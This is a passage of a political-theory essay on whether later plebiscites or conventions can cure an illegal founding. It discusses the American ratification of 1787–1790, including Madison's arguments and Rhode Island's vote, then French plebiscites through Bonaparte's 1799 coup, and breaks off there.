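# Ratifying an irregular founding after the fact: plebiscites, conventions and the case of a governing AI

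## Defective foundings and later ratification

Some governments begin illegally, by force, or without anyone's permission, and later seek approval from voters or an assembly. The convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 exceeded its instructions, and specially elected state conventions then approved the document by a procedure that existing law did not allow. In February 1800, French voters approved the constitution that followed Napoleon Bonaparte's coup of the previous November, with an official 99.9 per cent in favour.

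An irregular founding is the start of a regime or constitution that breaks the existing rules, rests on force or fraud, or lacks authorisation by those it governs. Both cases fit this definition, and both were later ratified, meaning that a vote or assembly approved the founding after the founders had acted or taken power. The Americans did not keep to the law, so legality cannot be the difference that most people sense between the two cases. Richard Kay's *The Illegality of the Constitution* (1987) cites the political scientist John W. Burgess, who thought that if Caesar or Napoleon had done what the American framers did, everyone would have called it a coup d'état.

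### Three defects

A founding can be defective because it was illegal under the previous rules. Kay explains legality with the example of a city ordinance. The ordinance is valid because the city passed it as its charter prescribes, the charter is valid because it follows an act of the legislature, and the act is valid because the constitution empowers the legislature to pass it. No higher law makes the constitution valid. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Kay holds that the whole structure rests on the social fact that the people who take part in the legal system accept a common rule for recognising what counts as law. He reserves "legality" for questions that arise under a settled rule of this kind, and uses "legitimacy" for the question of whether a society finds the rule itself acceptable, both in its contents and in its origins. He notes that a constitution with good contents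 might still fail to win respect if a foreign conqueror had issued it.

Illegality is always relative to some earlier set of rules, so any founding that replaces those rules from outside is illegal under them, however popular and peaceful it is.

Force or fraud is a separate defect, covering the threats, violence and deception by which founders take or hold power. Lack of authorisation is a further defect, which arises when the people whom the new regime governs never gave its founders the right to act for them. In his *Second Treatise of Government* of 1690, John Locke distinguished sharply between force and authorisation, complaining that amid the noise of war "many have mistaken the force of arms for the consent of the people". He linked illegality and lack of authorisation much more closely. He argued that someone who gains power by a route that the community's laws do not prescribe has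 no right to obedience, because the laws did not appoint him and "consequently" the people did not consent to him. That inference holds only where the laws themselves have the people's consent, and often they do not.

A founding can be illegal, forced or unauthorised without having the other two defects, as an invented case shows. Suppose that only a unanimous council of seven can replace an island's charter, but six of the seven replace it after the islanders have voted freely to be rid of it. This founding is illegal, but it is peaceful and the islanders have authorised it. In a second version, the seventh councillor also votes yes, but only after the harbourmaster threatens to burn down his house. The vote satisfies the charter, which contains no rule about threats, and the islanders still want the change, but the founding rests on force. In a third version, a shipping company appoints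 all seven councillors, and they replace the charter unanimously, openly and without threats, though no islander has ever had a say in the island's government. This founding is lawful and peaceful, but the islanders have not authorised it.

Finally, suppose the harbourmaster commits every fault at once. He dissolves the council at gunpoint, confiscates a fisherman's boat and governs by decree. A year later he sends his guards home, lets his opponents campaign, and asks the islanders whether he should stay. Six hundred say yes. The vote may well supply the authorisation he lacked. It does not make the dissolution of the council legal under the old charter, which gave popular votes no role, and it does not undo the wrongs of threatening the council and taking the boat. If the charter had let islanders confirm their officers' irregular acts, the same vote might also have repaired the illegality,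 but not those wrongs. If the guards had stayed beside the ballot box, the vote might have cured none of these faults. Locke likewise held that a usurper has no title until the people are at liberty to consent and have actually consented.

### Referendums, plebiscites and conventions

A referendum is any popular vote on a text or a question, whoever calls it. *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) traces the word to medieval assemblies, where a delegate who met an issue that his instructions did not cover would give an opinion *ad referendum*, that is, subject to ratification by the people who had sent him. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of referendum that a country can hold when it replaces its constitution. In an authorising referendum, held before drafting, voters commission an assembly to write a new text and may attach conditions,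 such as a deadline or a duty to bring the text back to them. In a ratificatory referendum, held at the end, voters accept or reject the text and, in doing so, judge whether the drafters kept to their mandate. After an irregular founding, there is often no such mandate, and voters are shown only the finished text, so a single yes vote has to both authorise and ratify it.

A plebiscite is a popular vote called by those in power, who choose the question and the date. By this definition it is one kind of referendum, and the term doesn't imply that the vote was fair or unfair, since elected governments call such votes too.

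Others distinguish plebiscites from referendums differently, or not at all. *The words 'plebiscite' and 'referendum' should not be used interchangeably* (Rose, 2015) argues that the two words have very different political connotations, and that those of "plebiscite" are negative. National laws also differ. *Plebiscite* (Biagi, 2016) finds that in Honduras a plebiscite concerns matters on which the authorities have made no previous decision, while in Colombia it asks voters to approve or reject a decision the executive has made. Australians by convention call a vote to amend the constitution a referendum and a vote on anything else a plebiscite.

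Scholars disagree just as widely about what distinguishes a plebiscite from a referendum. Biagi reports six rival criteria from the Italian constitutional lawyer Massimo Luciani. Some concern the object of the vote (a legal text or a political question, an ordinary matter or an exceptional one), and another concerns whether the people initiated it. Luciani himself prefers to ask whether voters are really lending legitimacy to a person, a party or an organ of state, whatever the question on the ballot paper. The French jurist Jean-Marie Denquin thinks it almost impossible to find an objective criterion, and other writers would drop "plebiscite" altogether and call every yes-or-no vote a referendum. Biagi starts from the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century votes that nearly everyone calls plebiscites. He sorts them by purpose (to settle who owns a territory, to settle the form of government,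 to express trust in one man) and applies the word to any modern vote with one of those purposes.

This oddly puts Scotland's 2014 independence vote under the same heading as Bonaparte's votes, so we can learn little from the label about how free a vote was. Greeks voted six times between 1920 and 1974 on whether to have a monarchy or a republic. Some of those votes were held under autocratic regimes and had a foregone conclusion, but the 1974 vote, held after the fall of the Colonels' military regime, was regarded as free and fair. The subject was the same each time, but the governments differed in whether they would allow a result that went against them.

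A ratifying convention is an assembly that voters elect solely to accept or reject a constitution. They elect a special body because an existing legislature has a stake in the outcome. Kay observes that when the legislature's own powers are in question, it is natural to regard it as a poor vehicle for what the people want. The American writer Noah Webster objected that voters choose a convention in the same way as a legislature, and commonly choose the same men, who are "neither wiser nor better" for the change of title. His objection counts against the idea that a convention is the people in some purer form. But a convention still has a practical advantage over a yes-or-no popular vote, because delegates can argue with one another before they vote.

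### Constituent power

Such votes and assemblies get their importance from the idea of constituent power, the supposed power of a people to make a constitution without any duty to obey the previous one. Its classic theorist, the French Revolutionary pamphleteer and politician Abbé Sieyès, contrasted it with constituted power, the power of legislatures, courts and governments, which exists only on the terms that a constitution sets. Kalyvas, in *Constituent Power*, quotes a passage in which constituent power "is not subordinated to a previous constitution". The reasoning, as Loughlin (2017) sets it out in *On Constituent Power*, is that no delegated power can alter the conditions of its own delegation, so the nation, which delegated the power, keeps the power to start again.

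If Sieyès was right, a breach of the old rules is no objection to a constitution that the people themselves have made. But it is hard to know when they have made one. Grimm (2016), in *Constituent Power and Limits of Constitutional Amendments in German Perspective*, calls constituent power a puzzle for constitutional theory, because a people cannot decide anything collectively until something has organised it. Someone has to call the vote, write the question and settle who may take part, and after an irregular founding this is usually the founder. Loughlin recalls that Napoleon bypassed this problem in 1804 by claiming, "I am the constituent power".

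Verdugo (2023), in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, describes how the theory served the rise of Augusto Pinochet's constitution in Chile and Hugo Chávez's political project in Venezuela. He argues that such uses are compatible with the theory's conventional form, which gives the people unlimited power and leaves room for a leader who claims to embody them. Its defenders have replied by building democratic limits into the concept, so that a document imposed from above would not count as the people's work. This saves the theory but weakens it somewhat, because much of the justification then comes from the limits rather than from the people's will.

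Jurists also disagree about whether a referendum can express constituent power. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that a referendum held under constitutional rules could not, because voters who act within a legal procedure are using a power that the constitution gave them, much as a parliament does. Another German jurist, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, answered that the people as voters and the people as sovereign are ultimately the same people. Colón-Ríos and colleagues agree with Böckenförde when the vote changes the fundamental content of a constitution. Schmitt's argument applies less to votes held outside the old constitution's procedures, as votes after a coup generally are. The simpler doubt about those votes is whether the organiser left anyone a real choice.

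### What ratification might do

Even if a ratification is entirely free, it is unclear what it achieves. At least three effects are possible: it might make past acts valid, give the regime authority from now on, or show that the regime already has authority.

The case of the harbourmaster and the boat shows the difference. If the islanders' vote makes past acts valid, the confiscation now counts as lawful and the fisherman has no claim to the boat. If the vote gives authority only from now on, the harbourmaster may lawfully confiscate a boat next month, but he owes the fisherman for the one he took last year. If the vote is evidence of authority he already had, that authority came from another source, perhaps the islanders' growing habit of bringing their quarrels to his court and paying his taxes without complaint. In that case, the confiscation was valid only if the habit was well enough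 established when he took the boat. Losing the vote would be evidence that he had never had authority or had since lost it.

Locke's wording suggests that the people's consent gives a usurper authority from that point on. Their consent confirms him in a power that he has "till then usurped", which seems to leave his earlier rule a usurpation.

Those who hold such votes seldom separate approval of the irregular founding from authorisation of what follows. As Biagi describes, when Louis-Napoleon, Bonaparte's nephew, called a plebiscite after his coup of December 1851, he asked the French both to confirm his authority and to delegate to him the power to draw up a new constitution. The confirmation was meant to legitimise the coup, and the delegation left him free to decide what came next. Voters had a single yes or no for both, whether they wanted to forgive the coup but refuse him that power,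 or deplored the coup but saw no better way forward.

### Four views and three questions

Writers on irregular foundings hold four broad views of what later ratification achieves. The first is that popular approval cures the defect, because the people are the source of all political authority and can adopt as their own what others did without permission. The second is that the vote only displays power, since a ruler who already controls the state can produce the result he wants. The third is that a regime gains authority when officials and citizens come to treat its rules as binding, whether or not anyone votes. The fourth is that a fair vote can authorise a regime to govern from then on but cannot authorise its founding retroactively, so the regime must still answer for how it began.

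These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the people could have refused. Anyone who thinks that approval cures a founding, or authorises it for the future, needs this to be true, but someone who rests authority on acceptance may consider a rigged ballot irrelevant. The second is what a yes vote proves. A majority of nine in ten might reflect enthusiasm, fear, or a judgement that the alternative was worse, and we cannot tell which from the figure alone. The third is what ratification changes afterwards for the courts that must decide whether the regime's early decrees were law, for the people it harmed on its way to power, and for citizens who voted no and must decide whether they owe it obedience.

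## The view that popular approval cures the defect

The practice of asking voters to approve a constitution began in Massachusetts during the American Revolution. Elsewhere, provincial conventions wrote most of the first state constitutions. These were emergency assemblies that were also running a war, and none of them submitted its text to the voters. Rakove's *The Super-Legality of the Constitution* (1999) describes how Massachusetts came to do otherwise. When its legislature, the General Court, claimed the authority to write a constitution, the town of Concord led a popular objection, insisting that voters should elect a convention for that purpose alone and that the towns should then vote on its draft. In 1778 the towns rejected a constitution that the General Court had drafted. A special convention drafted another, and the towns approved it in 1780.

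Supporters of the new procedure argued that it would rank a constitution above ordinary statutes. When two statutes conflict, courts follow the later one, so any later legislature can override a constitution that was enacted like a statute. Thomas Jefferson made this complaint about Virginia's constitution. Approval by the voters gives a constitution a source of authority that no legislature can match. Rakove adds that the Massachusetts procedure was not entirely clear, because the convention never specified how the towns should express their approval. It could be a matter of judgement whether a town that liked all but one article had voted yes or no.

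The Massachusetts towns' rejection of a constitution in 1778 is as important as their approval of another in 1780, because it showed that they could say no without disaster. After the 1778 vote, Massachusetts kept using an adapted version of its colonial charter. The later approval is therefore good evidence that the towns wanted the new constitution.

In Massachusetts, popular approval gave the constitution its rank above ordinary law. A few years later, supporters of the federal Constitution wanted popular approval to excuse a breach of law as well.

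### Article XIII and Article VII

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in March 1781. They joined thirteen states in a league under a Congress that could not levy taxes and in which each state had one vote. Article XIII declared the union perpetual and bound every state to observe the Articles "inviolably". Any alteration needed the agreement of Congress and then confirmation by every state's legislature, so a single state could block reform. In November 1782, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790* (2023), Rhode Island's lower house unanimously rejected an import duty that would have given Congress its own income.

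In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the "sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The delegates met in Philadelphia that summer, without Rhode Island, and wrote an entirely new constitution. Under its Article VII, the Constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine of them had approved it. From the record that Kay assembles, the departures from the existing rules were these:

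| Subject | Existing rule | What happened in 1787–1788 |
|---|---|---|
| The convention's task | To propose revisions to the Articles | The delegates wrote a replacement |
| The role of Congress | Congress had to agree to any alteration | Congress sent the text to the states without recommending it |
| The body that decided in each state | The legislature | A specially elected convention |
| The number of states needed | All thirteen | Nine |
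| The position of a state that refused | It could stop the change, and the union was perpetual | The other states could go ahead without it |

The convention's members had weak legal arguments. James Madison of Virginia claimed that the new government was a mere "alteration" of the old one. Edmund Randolph, also of Virginia, pointed out that Congress had asked for a constitution adequate to the country's needs, and said that it would be treason to their trust not to propose what they found necessary. John Lansing had already objected that New York would never have sent delegates if it had expected them to discuss a national government. Alexander Hamilton's argument that the convention could only recommend was better, since a recommendation binds nobody. But the convention also recommended a new way of approving its proposal, and that new method set aside Article XIII.

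Inside the convention, delegates hardly pretended to comply with the Articles of Confederation. When Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed sending the Constitution to the state legislatures as an amendment, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that Ellsworth wrongly supposed they were "proceeding on the basis of the Confederation". The delegates also deleted a request for Congress's approval, and Thomas Fitzsimmons observed that this would save Congress from having to act inconsistently with the Articles. Their motives were partly tactical. James Wilson of Pennsylvania said he didn't want to ask the legislatures because he knew they would oppose the plan.

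A tactical motive for seeking popular approval does not settle whether that approval could repair the breach. A litigant may appeal to a higher court only because he expects to lose in the lower one, and the higher court's judgment is still valid.

### Madison's two arguments

Madison argued in *Federalist No. 40* that the people had the authority to excuse the convention's irregularities. He published the essay in January 1788 as part of *The Federalist*, the series he wrote with Hamilton and John Jay in support of ratification. He admitted that the convention had departed from its commission in one respect, by seeking the approval of the people in nine states instead of the legislatures in all thirteen. He thought it absurd that a majority in one state, with a sixtieth of the country's population, could defeat the other twelve, and he noted that the Constitution's critics had hardly pressed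 the point. His main argument was that the convention's text had no force until the people approved it. They could reject it for good, but if they approved it, their approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities".

In its purest form, this view holds that political authority comes from the people, so the rules for changing a constitution are instructions from the people to their agents. Agents who break those instructions exceed their authority, but the people can still adopt what the agents did, because they cannot exceed their own authority. Once they do, nobody is left who can object on their behalf. Edmund Pendleton made the point at Virginia's ratifying convention. He asked the delegates to suppose that the Constitution had dropped from one of the planets, and that the people had found it and sent the delegates to consider it. He argued that they would still have to obey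 the people. On this view, it makes no difference who wrote a text, or with what permission, if the people are free to reject it.

Madison also thought that great changes could rarely begin lawfully, because a whole people cannot move spontaneously and together, so someone without authority has to make the first proposal. This is a good defence of an unauthorised draft, but not of an unauthorised government. The Philadelphia delegates went home in September 1787, and their plan took effect only after enough states had approved it. A general who seizes power and then calls a vote is already governing before the voters have approved.

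Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate who opposed the Constitution, rejected Madison's starting point. He argued that once the people had established state governments, their power did not return to them until those governments dissolved. Chief Justice John Marshall dismissed this argument in 1819, writing that the country had already settled whether the people could take back powers they had given. Americans who had justified their Revolution by the people's right to replace a government could hardly have agreed with Martin. But his objection raises the awkward question of which people had that right. Thirteen separate electorates voted in the name of a single American people that their votes were helping to create.

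Five days after the first essay appeared, Madison offered a different argument in *Federalist No. 43*, under which there was no defect for popular approval to cure. He asked how a solemn compact among the states could be set aside without the consent of them all. He appealed to necessity and self-preservation, and then, more tentatively, to the law of treaties. He suggested that because only the legislature had approved the Articles in many states, they had no higher standing than a treaty between independent countries. By the accepted doctrine, a breach of one article of a treaty is a breach of the whole and frees the other parties to declare it void. The states had broken the Articles often and seriously, so any state that complained of being left behind would have to answer for its own breaches.

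The treaty argument fits the events badly. A breach entitles the other parties to declare a treaty void, but no state did so. Klarman (2011), in *The Founding Revisited*, records that the Confederation Congress declared the Constitution duly ratified and set the date of the first national elections. The states were still using the institutions of a compact that Madison's argument left them free to treat as void.

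Opponents could also use the argument against the new Constitution. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts warned that if nine states out of thirteen could dissolve the old union, six out of nine could dissolve the new one. Popular ratification gave Madison an answer. If the Articles were only a treaty because legislatures had made them, a constitution that the people had approved was more than a treaty, and one state's breach would not release the others.

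### How the states voted

Small states generally ratified the Constitution by overwhelming votes, but several large ones nearly refused. Klarman gives the votes as 187 to 168 in Massachusetts, 89 to 79 in Virginia and 30 to 27 in New York. Ten delegates in Massachusetts or two in New York could have reversed their state's decision by changing sides. In New Hampshire, the Constitution's supporters, who called themselves Federalists, adjourned the convention before a vote they would probably have lost, and in June 1788 the state became the ninth to ratify. North Carolina's convention refused to ratify that summer, and the state stayed outside the union until November 1789.

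These results are the best evidence that the conventions were free to reject the Constitution. They also show that opponents could bargain, and ratification is more than a ceremony when founders have to make concessions to win it. Klarman thinks the swing delegates in Massachusetts would probably have voted against the Constitution if Federalists had not promised to support later amendments. Madison then narrowly won a seat in the first Congress, largely by promising to support a bill of rights, and pushed one through against resistance from both sides.

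The contest was not very fair, though. When opponents in the Pennsylvania legislature stayed away to prevent a quorum, a Federalist crowd dragged two of them back so that the legislature could call a convention. Federalist publishers then printed distorted reports of the convention's debates to make it seem that nobody opposed the Constitution. John Hancock, the governor of Massachusetts, backed ratification in exchange for support for his political ambitions. In Connecticut, a largely Federalist audience coughed and shuffled their feet while Antifederalists spoke. Klarman observes that the Federalists barely won even with such advantages. That makes it hard to claim that ratification expressed a clear popular wish.

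New York is the hardest case for anyone who equates the conventions with the people. Its voters elected a solid Antifederalist majority, and the convention ratified anyway. By the time the delegates voted, they knew that New Hampshire and Virginia had ratified, so they were deciding only whether New York would join a union that would exist without it. New York City was also threatening to secede from the state if they refused. The delegates may have reasoned well about this new situation. A convention lets delegates change their minds in response to events, which helps them decide well but weakens the claim that the voters approved the decision.

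### Rhode Island

Only Rhode Island put the Constitution directly to its voters. On 29 February 1788 its lower house rejected a ratifying convention by 43 votes to 15. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Struggle to Call State Convention* (2024), leaders of the Country party, which governed the state, then proposed sending the Constitution to the towns like any other controversial issue, and the legislature agreed by 42 votes to 12.

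On 24 March the freemen, broadly the men who owned land, voted in their town meetings. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Rhode Island Democracy Rejects the Constitution* (2021) explains that each man declared his vote in public and either signed a list or had the clerk record his name. The Constitution lost by 2,714 votes to 238. This was the only time in the process that voters decided on the text themselves.

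The figures exaggerate the defeat because Federalists boycotted the vote. In seven of the thirty towns nobody voted yes. Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Ratification of U.S. Constitution Question (March 1788)* puts turnout below half, so fewer than 46 per cent of eligible voters voted no. This doesn't prove that a majority opposed the Constitution. But the Country party also won the state elections of 1788, 1789 and 1790, so the boycott probably didn't hide a majority in favour.

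Federalists condemned the referendum as undemocratic, even though they were campaigning for a constitution in the name of "We the People". A critic who signed himself "A Freeman" made a more serious objection. He questioned whether voters across the state could have had the time or opportunity to examine the text properly, and he feared that "artful and designing men" would spread falsehoods at the meetings. His argument is a reason to prefer a convention, but it does not justify counting the people of Rhode Island as having approved.

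For almost two years the legislature refused to call a convention, citing the referendum as the will of the people. The new federal government began work in March 1789 and treated Rhode Island as foreign. By August, Providence and Newport were asking Congress to exempt them from the tonnage duties charged on foreign ships. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution describes what followed. In January 1790 Governor John Collins broke a tie in the upper house in favour of a convention. The convention met in March and voted 41 to 28 to adjourn without deciding. On 18 May the United States Senate passed a bill discriminating against Rhode Island's commerce. On 29 May the convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

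According to Klarman, the apportionment of seats in Rhode Island's convention also somewhat favoured Federalist areas. The margin was so narrow that either the apportionment or the threatened sanctions may have decided the result.

### Who counted as the people

In all these contests, the voters were a minority of the population. Women could not vote, with at most rare exceptions. Neither could enslaved people, who numbered nearly 700,000 in a population of about 3.9 million at the first census in 1790. Most states also required voters to own property or pay taxes, although New York let all free adult men vote for convention delegates. Native nations had no say either, and some western settlers supported the Constitution because they wanted a federal army strong enough to control those nations.

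Even among voters, representation could be very unequal. Klarman reports that South Carolina's coastal districts, with fewer than 29,000 people, had 143 delegates at its convention. The inland districts had nearly four times as many people but only 93 delegates. The mainly Federalist coast therefore had about six times as many delegates per person as the inland districts.

Kay regards these defects as largely beside the point for his purpose, which is to explain why Americans of the time found the Constitution legitimate. In his view, the state conventions were as close to a direct expression of popular sovereignty as the accepted beliefs and institutions of the period allowed. That may well explain why the people who could vote accepted the result, but not how their approval could authorise a government over people who couldn't. An enslaved man in Virginia had no part in making or replacing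 the Articles and no vote for the convention, though his owner probably had one. If authority comes from the people whom a government rules, the approval of 1788 could cure the defect only for some of them.

A wider franchise would have met that objection but would not have guaranteed that the approved text was just. Levinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution* (2014), stresses that a sovereign people can make horrendous decisions. He cites the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman, who imagines a properly adopted amendment making Christianity the state religion and banning the public worship of other gods. Ackerman says that, as a judge, he would have a duty to uphold it. Anyone who holds that popular approval confers authority must either accept some conclusion of this kind or say which decisions are beyond the people's power.

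### The modern dispute

Ackerman is also the leading modern defender of the view that an illegal founding can still earn authority from the public. He and Neal Katyal set out the argument for 1787–1788 in *Our Unconventional Founding* (1995), and Ackerman developed it in his series *We the People*. As Rakove summarises the theory, the Federalists' project was "flagrantly illegal" but gained legitimacy through five stages, which Ackerman calls signalling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. Roughly, reformers announce that they want fundamental change, put forward a plan, persuade existing institutions to start the process for deciding on it, win approval, and then secure the new order against remaining resistance.

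The theory is persuasive because other people could have stopped the Federalists along the way. State legislatures chose the delegates to Philadelphia. Congress agreed to send the text to the states, the legislatures (except Rhode Island's) called elections, and voters chose the delegates to the ratifying conventions. Ackerman argues in general terms, in a passage that Barnett (2014) quotes in *We the People*, that reformers earn their special authority when they have to "return repeatedly to the voters". This improves on Madison's argument because a founder can arrange one vote much more easily than he can control a long series of decisions by different bodies.

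Barnett objects that Ackerman never specifies how much support is enough, or from whom. Without a threshold known in advance, a historian can decide afterwards which political victories counted as the people's voice. The objection is much stronger against Ackerman's claim that Americans changed their constitution in the twentieth century without altering its text than against his claims about the founding. Article VII set the threshold in advance at nine states, and Barnett grants that Congress made the revolutionary nature of the change clear by referring it to state conventions. Still, the framers chose that number themselves, because they didn't expect all thirteen states to ratify.

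Ackerman's Yale colleague Akhil Amar denies that there was any illegality to overcome. By Rakove's account, Amar's *The Consent of the Governed* (1994) adopts Madison's treaty argument that the states' violations had already ended the binding force of the Articles, so Americans were free to exercise their natural right to change their governments. Ackerman and Katyal reply that Madison failed to persuade the other framers. Rakove agrees, and thinks Amar also misunderstands how the early United States divided sovereignty between the states and the union. Since the framers did not act on the argument, it looks more like a justification found afterwards than the legal basis of what they did, though their disbelief does not prove it legally wrong.

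Kay holds that the Constitution was plainly illegal and that popular approval made it legitimate but not legal. This differs subtly from the view that approval blotted out the errors. On Kay's account, it was still true in 1800 that the framers had not followed Article XIII, but that no longer had any bearing on whether Americans should obey the Constitution. Kay is also struck by how quickly the Constitution's opponents changed their minds. Luther Martin, who had denied that the people could act outside their existing governments, soon became known as the Federalist "bull-dog". The legal scholar John Hart Ely inferred from such changes that the losers had accepted the legitimacy of the majority's verdict.

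Ely's inference is plausible, but the vote was not the only thing that changed the critics' minds. Kay points out that the new arrangements fitted common ideas of republican government, and that once the Constitution was in force, its critics had to justify the disruption of replacing it. Many might have accepted a workable government even if they had thought the vote unfair.

Rakove disputes Ackerman's use of the word "illegal". He asks who would have charged the framers, in what court, and what punishment they would have faced. This proves little, since a legislature commits no crime by passing an invalid law, but the law is still invalid. His better argument is about the authority of the Articles and most of the early state constitutions, which Americans had improvised during a revolution, before they had worked out what made a constitution superior to ordinary law. By 1787, thanks largely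 to Massachusetts, they had a clearer idea. The Federalists broke the Articles to meet this higher standard, and Rakove calls the result "super-legality".

He argues persuasively that conventions were a better foundation than legislatures. Using them helped the Federalists win, and it also meant that no state legislature could later claim to have enacted the Constitution and so have the power to repeal it. But the states had promised one another not to change the union without unanimous consent, and that was still a promise even though legislatures had made it. The case for seeking popular approval in each state does not explain why nine states could act without the other four.

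### Barnett's objection to majority consent

Even if the Federalists were right on every legal point, Barnett would deny that the votes gave the Constitution authority over everyone. People can bind themselves by consenting, he argues, but "anything less than unanimous consent simply cannot bind nonconsenting persons". The 187 delegates who voted yes in Massachusetts could not consent for the 168 who voted no, or for the people those 168 represented. Defenders of majority rule often answer that dissenters have consented tacitly, by voting, by living in the country or by going along with the government. Barnett rejects all three arguments, and adds that nobody asked the minority whether it agreed to be governed by the majority.

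Taken strictly, this objection rules out every government with a territory, and Barnett accepts that no such government could obtain unanimous consent. He therefore places sovereignty in each individual rather than in a collective people. On his account, a constitution binds lawmakers rather than the people, and its purpose is to protect the rights that each person keeps. This is a possible basis for authority, but it requires no vote, so anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that popular approval cured the founding.

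A less ambitious reply is that a fair vote gives the losers a reason to accept the outcome, even if a majority's approval doesn't amount to everyone's consent. People who share a territory have to settle some questions together, and a fair vote is a way to do so. A Massachusetts farmer who opposed the Constitution could reasonably accept defeat because he had as much chance as his opponents to elect a delegate and change the result. Klarman notes that the state's opponents did accept losing more easily because they felt they had had a fair hearing. But people whom the law excluded from voting did not have this reason to accept the result, and a farmer in inland South Carolina had only a weak version of it.

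### Could unanimity in 1790 cure the breach of 1788?

By the end of May 1790 all thirteen states had ratified the Constitution. It may seem that this finally satisfied Article XIII, and that the breach lasted only as long as North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed out.

This does not satisfy the letter of the Articles. Article XIII required state legislatures to confirm any alteration, but conventions had ratified the Constitution. A legislature's later conduct could perhaps count as confirmation, since Rhode Island's legislature elected two senators and ordered state officers to swear an oath to the Constitution within weeks of the vote. But the Confederation Congress had never agreed to the change, and by 1790 it no longer existed. Article XIII also required consent before an alteration, but the new government had by then operated for more than a year without Rhode Island.

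A better argument treats the late votes as waivers. Suppose a tenant knocks down a wall without his landlord's permission, and the landlord later tells him that he likes the larger room. The tenant still broke the lease by taking down the wall, but the landlord has given up his complaint. Article XIII protected each state from changes to the union that it had not accepted. If every state later accepted the change, none could still complain, even though the change was unlawful at first.

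A waiver has to be free, however, and of the two states that joined late, North Carolina gave its waiver more freely than Rhode Island. North Carolina refused, waited for more than a year, and joined after Congress had proposed amendments. Klarman mentions that some of its citizens were tired of being associated with Rhode Island, which is hardly coercion. Rhode Island joined under a threat to its trade. Article IV of the old Articles had entitled its citizens to trade in the other states on the same terms as the people who lived there. The other states abandoned that agreement, and the Senate then used the loss of this right to press Rhode Island into joining.

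A Federalist could answer that Rhode Island had chosen to be a foreign country, and that countries may set whatever terms they like for foreign trade. But this assumes that the other states had the right to end the old union without Rhode Island, and its consent in 1790 was supposed to make up for the lack of that right.

The Federalists did respect the limit that Madison and Wilson had argued for in Philadelphia, that the Constitution would bind only the states that ratified it. Congress did not put the federal tariff into effect in Rhode Island until 14 June 1790, after the state had joined. Rhode Islanders had therefore lived under no federal rule that their vote could make lawful in retrospect. They had been wronged by losing the old union and their power to keep it as it was. They could forgive that loss in 1790, but by then they could no longer vote to keep the Confederation.

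## The view that the vote only displays power

Sceptics about later ratification think a yes vote shows that a ruler has power but doesn't give the ruler a right to it. When Rhode Island's convention ratified the Constitution in 1790, the new federal government was already operating in the states around it. Sceptics think founders are usually in an even stronger position when they ask for approval, because they already control the army, the police and the press and mean to keep control however people vote.

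Victor Hugo made the argument with a story in *Napoléon le Petit*, which he published from exile in 1852, having fled France after Louis-Napoleon's coup the previous December. A brigand and his gang stop a stagecoach at night. The passengers outnumber them but are unarmed and half asleep. The brigand shoots the ones who resist, makes the rest lie face down in the road and empties their trunks. Then he says he wants to be in order with the law. He makes the passengers sign, with pistols to their heads, a paper saying that everything he took was already his and that they grant it to him freely.

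The story's point holds even if one passenger admires the brigand and would gladly have given him a watch. That passenger's signature looks exactly like the others, and the brigand would have kept the watch without it. Sceptics can therefore admit that many voters were sincere, provided they can show that the outcome did not depend on what the voters wanted.

French governments held nine votes of this kind between 1793 and 1870, with two questions in 1795. The official results were roughly these:

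| Year | What voters approved | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | A republican constitution | 1.8 million | 12,000 |
| 1795 | A replacement constitution | 1.06 million | 50,000 |
| 1795 | Two-thirds of seats for sitting members | 205,000 | 109,000 |
| 1800 | The constitution that followed Bonaparte's coup | 3,011,007 | 1,562 |
| 1802 | Bonaparte as consul for life | 3.6 million | 8,272 |
| 1804 | A hereditary Empire | 3.5 million | 2,569 |
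| 1815 | Constitutional changes after Napoleon's return | 1.5 million | 5,700 |
| 1851 | Louis-Napoleon's authority and his power to write a constitution | 7,481,231 | 647,292 |
| 1852 | The restoration of the Empire | 7,824,189 | 253,145 |
| 1870 | Liberal reforms of the Empire | over 7.3 million | over 1.5 million |

### The votes of 1793 and 1795

In September 1792 the National Convention, the assembly that abolished the monarchy, declared that France could have no constitution unless the people accepted it. The historian Malcolm Crook notes in *French Elections, 1789-1848* that France in this decade became the first country in Europe to offer the vote to most adult men. In the summer of 1793 voters met in local assemblies, where they could hear the new constitution read and discuss it before voting. Between a quarter and a third of eligible men took part, and nearly all of them approved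 it. That October the Convention suspended the constitution until the end of the war, and it never took effect.

The Convention wrote another constitution in 1795 and also asked voters to approve decrees that reserved two-thirds of the seats in the new legislature for its own members. The decrees were unpopular, especially in Paris, where many assemblies recorded a unanimous no without stating how many men had voted. The official count left those votes out. In October, Parisians who rejected the result rose against the Convention, and Napoleon Bonaparte, then a young general, helped put them down with artillery.

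After these two votes, a French constitution without popular approval would have looked irregular. But the Convention had already shown that a government could shelve what voters had approved and leave out votes it disliked.

### Brumaire and the vote of 1800

The Directory, the five-man executive that the 1795 constitution created, treated elections no better. Rabnett, in *Support for Napoleon's Empire*, recounts that the Directory annulled the results in 49 departments in 1797 and kept another 121 elected deputies out of office in 1798. When Bonaparte addressed the upper chamber during his coup, he reminded its members that they had themselves violated the constitution. Some historians still sympathize with this defence. Jourdan (2008), in *Le Dix-huit Brumaire de Napoléon Bonaparte*, discusses the account by Patrice Gueniffey, who treats the coup as a slightly tense way of resolving a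 serious crisis of state.

The coup took place on 9 and 10 November 1799, or 18 and 19 Brumaire in the revolutionary calendar. Soldiers drove the lower chamber from its hall at Saint-Cloud, outside Paris. Corréard writes in *La France sous le Consulat* that the victors then hurried to dress the events in legality. The remaining members of the two purged chambers passed a law handing the government to three provisional consuls: Bonaparte, Roger Ducos and Sieyès, the theorist of constituent power.

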